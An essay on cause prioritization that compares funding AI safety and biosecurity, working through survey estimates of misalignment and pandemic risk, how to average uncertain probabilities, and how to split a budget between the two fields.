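In an autumn 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median probability of about 5% to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The 2026 question covered every cause, so its median somewhat overstates the risk from AI. Commenters also objected that the organizers had mostly invited people who already shared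 their outlook.

A smaller project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that the worried group estimated AI risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

None of these sources gives a biological estimate alongside its AI one, so the next table uses two values of b for each, Ord's 1 in 30 and a lower 1%. The table also includes David Dalrymple's January 2026 estimate.

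| Source | AI risk | Threshold ratio if b is 1 in 30 | Threshold ratio if b is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | 290,000 | 990,000 |
| Summit attendees, 2026 (all causes) | 25% | 9.7 | 33 |
| Worried group in the 22-person project | 25% | 9.7 | 33 |
| Musk | about 20% | 7.3 | 25 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 3.2 to 9.7 | 11 to 33 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | 3.2 to 7.3 | 11 to 25 |
| Hubinger (next decade) | over 10% | over 3.2 | over 11 |
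| Dalrymple, 2026 | 5–8% | 1.5 to 2.5 | 5.2 to 8.6 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | about 5% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Sceptics in the 22-person project | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gives no number but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The upper limit this implies depends on what counts as a nuclear holocaust. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, while Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. With b at 1 in 30, LeCun's threshold ratio is below 1.2 using the superforecasters' estimate and below 0.03 using Ord's.

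Yampolskiy's estimate alone doesn't determine which field he should prefer, because his ratio holds only if f is constant. If f falls in proportion to (1 − a)², his threshold ratio with b at 1 in 30 is 0.003, and he should choose biosecurity at almost any R.

The bottom row is also misleading because it combines the sceptics' AI estimate with a biological risk of 1 in 30, which few of them are likely to believe. The sceptics in the smaller project were mostly superforecasters. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens. If the sceptics share the tournament superforecasters' figure of 0.012% for biological risk, their threshold ratio is 8.3 instead of 0.03. A low AI estimate favours biosecurity only for someone who is much less sceptical about pandemics than about AI.

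Karger suspected that such differences come partly from a general sense of how fragile or resilient the world is. The worried group and the sceptics each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood one another's arguments by the end, but they hardly changed their views. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and the best one they found would on average close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. If a general outlook raises or lowers the odds of both catastrophes by the same factor, it does not change the threshold ratio, so people who disagree about the level of risk could still agree on which cause to fund.

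### Forecasts of large death tolls

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert forecasts from May and June 2026 of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert on its panel put the chance of AI causing such an event by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the figure for all causes was 15%.

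The panel gave no separate figure for pandemics, but these numbers limit how large it could be. If AI and other causes are independent, a 10% AI risk and a 15% total leave about 5.6% for everything else. If all of that came from pandemics, the ratio of AI odds to pandemic odds would be 1.9. If pandemics made up a third of it, roughly their share of the non-AI risk in the superforecasters' 2022 answers, the ratio would be 5.9. These ratios are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Some experts also argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes.

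AI systems now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly predictions from leading models, which search for evidence and explain their answers. Harford reports that the predicted chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for all causes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this holds for less ordinary ones, which would include human extinction.

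### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

A death toll of 10% is a poor proxy for existential catastrophe, as the tournament's forecasts show. The superforecasters put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 at 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for pathogens, a ratio of only 1.2. For extinction, the ratio was 32. These figures imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with fewer than 1% of pandemics of that scale. AI safety's large lead among superforecasters therefore rests almost entirely on their belief that humanity would survive even a terrible pandemic.

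A catastrophe that leaves survivors could still cause a permanent collapse if they never rebuild. Suppose one in ten such catastrophes does, whether the cause is AI or a pathogen. The superforecasters' AI risk then rises from 0.38% to about 0.56%, their biological risk rises from 0.012% to about 0.19%, and the threshold ratio falls from 32 to 2.9. Nobody has good evidence about how often civilization would recover from losing a large part of its population, and few of the published estimates address the question.

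Counting loss of control, by contrast, raises the threshold ratio, because forecasts of extinction leave it out. Greenblatt has guessed that only about a quarter of AI takeovers would cause literal human extinction. If the tournament's AI experts agreed, and thought every takeover would be an existential catastrophe, their 3% forecast for extinction would imply a misalignment probability of 12%. Their threshold ratio would rise from 3.0 to 13.4.

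Estimates of p(doom) have the same ambiguity. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control. Sources can also differ on what one person's estimate means. Scribner describes Amodei's as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

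### Different time horizons

The tournament's forecasts end in 2100, Ord's around 2120 and Hubinger's within a decade. The 20-year gap between the first two makes little difference, but pairing Hubinger's estimate with Ord's compares a decade of misalignment risk with a century of pandemic risk, which favors biosecurity. If only ten years of pandemic risk are counted, at Ord's yearly rate, Hubinger's threshold ratio is at least 33. If AI makes pandemic risk five times as high in those years, the ratio is at least 6.5.

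The sceptics in the 22-person project were closer to the worried group in their longer-term forecasts. They gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important work by 2100, slightly more than the worried group did. When Karger's team asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group gave 40%. Such outcomes included not only extinction but also, for example, misuse of AI that halves the population and makes the survivors' lives much worse. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about when the danger would come.

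Over a thousand years, biological risk at Ord's yearly rate would reach 29%. The threshold ratio would then be 1.1 for the sceptics and 1.7 for the worried group, so both groups would prefer biosecurity if it had a fairly small advantage in tractability. But if aligned AI ended pandemic risk around 2100, the biological risk would stop at about 2.5%, and the ratios would be 17 and 26.

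## How uncertainty and budgets change the answer

Many people can't settle on a single misalignment probability. Someone might think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or hard, with a 60% chance. To use the break-even rule, they have to combine these into one probability.

If f is the same in both cases, the value used for a should be its ordinary mean, 30.5%. The gain from AI safety work, f × a × (1 − b), rises linearly with a, and the gain from biosecurity work, g × b × (1 − a), falls linearly. Calculating the gains from the average a therefore gives the same result as calculating them in each case and then averaging. The table does this for a biological risk of 1 in 30, with f at 1% and g at 5%, so R is 5.

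| Case | Gain from AI safety work | Gain from biosecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 16.5 in 10,000 |
| a = 60% | 58.0 in 10,000 | 6.7 in 10,000 |
| Average | 29.5 in 10,000 | 11.6 in 10,000 |

AI safety work does about 2.5 times as much good on average. This agrees with the break-even rule, which on these inputs favors AI safety work when the odds of misalignment exceed 0.17 (a probability of 14.7%). The mean probability of 30.5% gives odds of 0.44. But someone who used the geometric mean of the two probabilities (the square root of their product) would get 7.7%, or odds of 0.08, and choose biosecurity.

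Averaging the odds is also a mistake. The odds in the two cases are 0.01 and 1.5, and their mean, 0.76, would give a threshold ratio of 21.9. Averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result to odds gives the correct ratio of 12.7.

### When a geometric mean makes sense

Many forecasters favour combining people's predictions with a geometric mean, usually of the odds. In this example that gives 11.0%, still below the break-even. Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that this method beat the ordinary mean on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters, and a later test on about 850 Metaculus questions had the same result. One likely reason is that differences between very low estimates barely change the ordinary mean. If one expert says 10%, the mean is about 5% whether the other says 0.1% or 0.01%, even if the second has inside information.

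*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging experts' probabilities with the ordinary mean instead of taking the geometric mean of their odds. If two experts put an event at 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. The post's main objection to the geometric method is that its answers can contradict one another. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric method assigns 32.5% to every event, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%.

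Commenters on the post gave counterexamples to using the ordinary mean. If nine people put your chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the ordinary mean is about 1 in 100, which would justify buying tickets. Another commenter simulated experts who had seen different amounts of the same evidence. The geometric method did better because the experts with more extreme forecasts had usually seen more of the evidence.

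These examples are about how to learn from other people. Once someone has decided that two descriptions of the world are equally likely, the laws of probability require taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities they give. Suppose you flip a fair coin to choose between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean would give 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, but the two must add up to 100%.

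Someone who got the 1% and the 60% from two experts therefore has to decide how to interpret the disagreement. If one expert is basically right and the other basically wrong, the combined estimate is 30.5%. If each expert has part of the evidence, an estimate nearer 11% may be better, which is low enough to favour biosecurity when R is 5.

### A distribution built from a survey

A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applied this kind of analysis to a range of estimates. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI risk. The essay used a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in turn. For example, alignment has to be hard, and a misaligned system has to gain enough power to disempower humanity. The estimates came from 42 readers of three online forums, who gave a probability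 for each of six steps, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

Multiplying the typical answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of them and 50% or more in about 5%. One low answer keeps the product low however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise that.

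The headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean of the simulated odds. The ordinary mean was 9.65%. With biological risk at 1 in 30, the threshold ratio is 0.47 using the geometric mean and 3.1 using the ordinary mean. For anyone who thinks R is between those values, the choice of average determines which cause ranks higher.

The 1.6% geometric mean is the wrong figure for this purpose. A commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulations had a risk above 35%, and those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability. The author didn't insist on the geometric mean and said the shape of the distribution mattered more than any average.

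A more serious objection to both averages is that picking each step's answer from a different person assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. If one person puts all six steps at 10% and another puts them all at 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%. The author replied that the correlations in the survey were mostly small, but when the author kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, which raises the threshold ratio to 6.1.

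The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question. Other commenters objected that the model's chain of six necessary steps leaves out any other route to catastrophe. They expected a model with several routes to produce much higher numbers. The author agreed that the choice of model needed separate treatment.

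The essay shows that a person can believe misalignment risk is probably below 3% and still have good reason to act on a figure of 10% or more, though it doesn't establish that the risk is low.

### If work achieves less when the danger is greater

The mean of a is enough only if f doesn't change with a. If it does, the comparison must use the mean of f × a instead. When a is equally likely to be 1% or 60%, about 98% of the expected misalignment risk lies in the 60% case, so the comparison barely changes even if AI safety work achieves nothing in the 1% case because companies would fix the faults anyway.

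The answer depends on f in the 60% case. The next table keeps the earlier inputs (b at 1 in 30, g at 5%, and f at 1% when a is close to zero) and applies the three tractability assumptions used for high misalignment estimates.

| How f changes with a | f when a is 60% | Average gain from AI safety work | AI safety gain ÷ biosecurity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 29.5 in 10,000 | 2.5 |
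| Falls with (1 − a) | 0.4% | 12.1 in 10,000 | 1.04 |
| Falls with (1 − a)² | 0.16% | 5.1 in 10,000 | 0.44 |

Biosecurity becomes the better choice once f in the dangerous case drops below about 0.38%. But f could also be higher in the dangerous case than in the safer one. If few people make a serious effort in the 60% case, another unit of work might remove 2% of the risk, and AI safety would then do five times as much good as biosecurity.

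Correlation between the two risks also matters. Someone who thinks the world may be generally fragile will expect a and b to be high together. If b is 0.5% in the easy case and 6.2% in the dangerous one, its mean stays at 1 in 30. With f constant, AI safety's advantage still rises from 2.5 to 3.9, because most of the pandemics that biosecurity work could prevent would occur in futures that AI is likely to end.

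### Why R should not be averaged

Averaging is more likely to mislead with R. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. Its mean is 5.05, which makes biosecurity look about five times as tractable as AI safety. But 1 ÷ R, the tractability of AI safety relative to biosecurity, is also equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, so its mean is 5.05 too, which makes AI safety look about five times as tractable as biosecurity.

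This resembles the two envelopes paradox, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other and a faulty calculation makes swapping always seem better. Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a version with one human and two elephants. If the elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be half or twice the human's, each side seems 1.25 times as valuable as the other when the other's happiness is used as the unit. When the uncertainty is purely factual, measuring everything on one scale solves the problem. If the human's happiness is known to be 1, the elephants' expected happiness is 1.25, so the elephants take priority.

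AI safety and biosecurity work can both be measured by how much they raise the probability of survival. How much risk a dollar removes is a factual question, so we can average the gain from each kind of work and compare the two averages. (Reducing Suffering argues that there is no such solution for moral uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how much the long-term future matters compared with people alive today.) If f and g don't depend on the sizes of the risks, the right value of R is the mean of g divided by the mean of f. This can be very different from the mean of R, as these three people's beliefs show. All of them think R is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10.

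| What the person is unsure about | Mean g ÷ mean f | Break-even if b is 1 in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Only biosecurity: f is 1%, g is 0.1% or 10% | 5.05 | 14.8% |
| Both: f is 1% and g is 10%, or the reverse | 1 | 3.3% |
| Only AI safety: g is 1%, f is 0.1% or 10% | 0.20 | 0.7% |

The mean of R is the right figure to use only for the first person. Uncertainty about a field raises its expected value here because the high possibility adds far more than the low one takes away. In the first row, 99% of the expected benefit of biosecurity comes from the possibility that g is 10%, so the decision depends on how seriously to take that optimistic case.

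*1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* (EdoArad, 2023) explains the same mistake in cost-effectiveness estimates. A commenter illustrated it with two malaria charities. One buys bednets for $1 each, and the other will pay either $0.50 or $1.50 each, with equal probability. The average price is the same, but $100 buys 100 nets through the first charity and an average of 133 through the second. The safe method is to average what a fixed amount of money achieves.

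Another commenter noted that average cost per unit of effect becomes infinite or undefined if there is any chance of no effect. R has the same problem, since some AI safety work may achieve nothing. If f is equally likely to be zero or 2% and g is 3%, R has no finite mean. R should instead be calculated from the mean of f, which is 1%, giving 3.

When everything is uncertain and possibly linked, the rule is to choose AI safety if:

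mean of [f × a × (1 − b)] > mean of [g × b × (1 − a)]

In practice, this means listing a few scenarios, giving each a probability, and calculating both gains in every one before averaging.

### Splitting a whole budget

A large enough budget should be split between both fields, because each extra dollar achieves less as a field grows. Elga and colleagues' model assumes linear returns, which would rarely lead to a split at Ord's levels of risk. Suppose $1 billion removes a tenth of either original risk, however much people have already spent. The ratio of survival probability to addressability then starts at 90 for AI and 290 for pandemics, and the money should go to the field with the lower ratio. Eliminating the AI risk would raise its ratio only to 100, so pandemics would get nothing until AI was completely safe.

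Logarithmic returns give a more sensible answer. Let F and G again be the fractions of risk that a doubling of resources removes in AI safety and biosecurity. The proportional rise in humanity's chance of survival from one more dollar is then proportional to:

- F × odds of a ÷ size of the AI safety field, for AI safety
- G × odds of b ÷ size of the biosecurity field, for biosecurity

If one of these is larger, moving a dollar towards that field improves the result. The best split makes them equal, which happens when:

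AI safety resources ÷ biosecurity resources = (F × odds of a) ÷ (G × odds of b)

With Ord's figures and F equal to G, the best ratio of AI safety to biosecurity spending is 1/9 divided by 1/29, or about 3.2, so AI safety should get 76% of the total and biosecurity 24%. The threshold ratio is also 3.2, because at the best split the next dollar does as much good in either field.

| Misalignment probability (b = 1 in 30) | Best AI safety share if G = F | Best AI safety share if G = 3 × F |
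|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 34% |
| 10% | 76% | 52% |
| 25% | 91% | 76% |
| 50% | 97% | 91% |

The next dollar should go to whichever field is below its share. AI safety has about 87% of the two fields' full-time specialists, and about 95% of the money if we compare all listed AI funders with the largest biosecurity funder. So on Ord's figures, with G equal to F, the next dollar should go to biosecurity. If we count $1 billion of well-targeted biosecurity spending, AI safety has only 65% of the money, and the next dollar should go to AI safety.

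The shares describe the two fields as a whole, so a small donor with $10,000 should normally give all of it to whichever field is below its share. A funder with hundreds of millions of dollars might close the gap before spending its whole budget, and should then fund both. If AI safety staff stayed at 1,100, biosecurity would reach its share on Ord's figures at about 340 specialists, slightly more than twice the current number.

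Getting the split slightly wrong loses little value. On the same figures, moving the existing staff to the best split would do as much good as enlarging both fields by about 5%, and moving the existing money would do as much good as increasing both budgets by 20%. These gains are worthwhile, but attracting new people and donors could easily matter more.

Uncertainty about a also affects how the budget should be split. For the person who thinks a is equally likely to be 1% or 60%, the best AI safety share is 93% if G equals F and F is the same in both cases. Using the geometric mean of 7.7% would lower that share to 71% and give biosecurity four times as much as it should get.

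### Whether the exact probability matters above 1%

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that most of the effort to estimate P(doom) precisely is unnecessary. Its author thinks a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and the other dangers are all below 1%. Finding where the probability lies between 1% and 99% would then hardly change priorities. The author also expects people to pursue much the same projects at either end of that range, since they need to try as many as possible.

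A commenter objected that this leaves out tractability. Under the break-even formula, the objection succeeds when R times the odds of b exceeds 1/99, because the break-even is then above 1% and some misalignment probabilities above 1% favour biosecurity.

| Biological risk (b) | Highest R at which every a above 1% favours AI safety |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.34% (ten years at Ord's yearly rate) | 3.0 |
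| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.012% (the tournament's superforecasters) | 84 |

If pandemic risk is only just below 1%, as the post allows, the claim holds only if biosecurity is no more tractable than AI safety. If R is 6.9, the staff ratio, b has to be below about 1 in 680. The superforecasters could accept the claim easily, but Ord and Cotra could accept it only if AI safety were at least as tractable as biosecurity. The claim also assumes that f doesn't collapse at very high values of a.

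Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation, because the chance of survival rises from 1% to 10%. In a reply, the post's author argued that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would have the same effect, but that cut improves the chance of survival by just a tenth, from 90% to 99%. The starting probability therefore matters a great deal when comparing such projects with work on another risk.

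The value of a also affects budgets even when it doesn't change which field comes first. With b at 1% and G equal to F, AI safety's best share is 50% if a is 1%, 92% if a is 10%, and 99% if a is 50%. Raising a from 10% to 50% hardly changes AI safety's budget but cuts biosecurity's by a factor of eight.

Another commenter, who works on prioritization, would rather have a robust and widely believed estimate than billions of dollars for reducing risk, partly to set budgets and partly because the estimate could determine whether some actions help or harm. For example, a government deciding whether to race for advanced AI has to weigh the chance of an accidental catastrophe against the danger of a rival developing it first.

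The person torn between 1% and 60% can roughly calculate what such an estimate is worth. With R at 5 and f constant, they should choose AI safety if they must decide now. If they could first learn which probability was right, they would choose biosecurity in the 1% case, and their expected gain per unit would rise from 29.5 to 37.3 in 10,000. If returns stayed constant over $100 million, finding out would be worth up to about $21 million of it.
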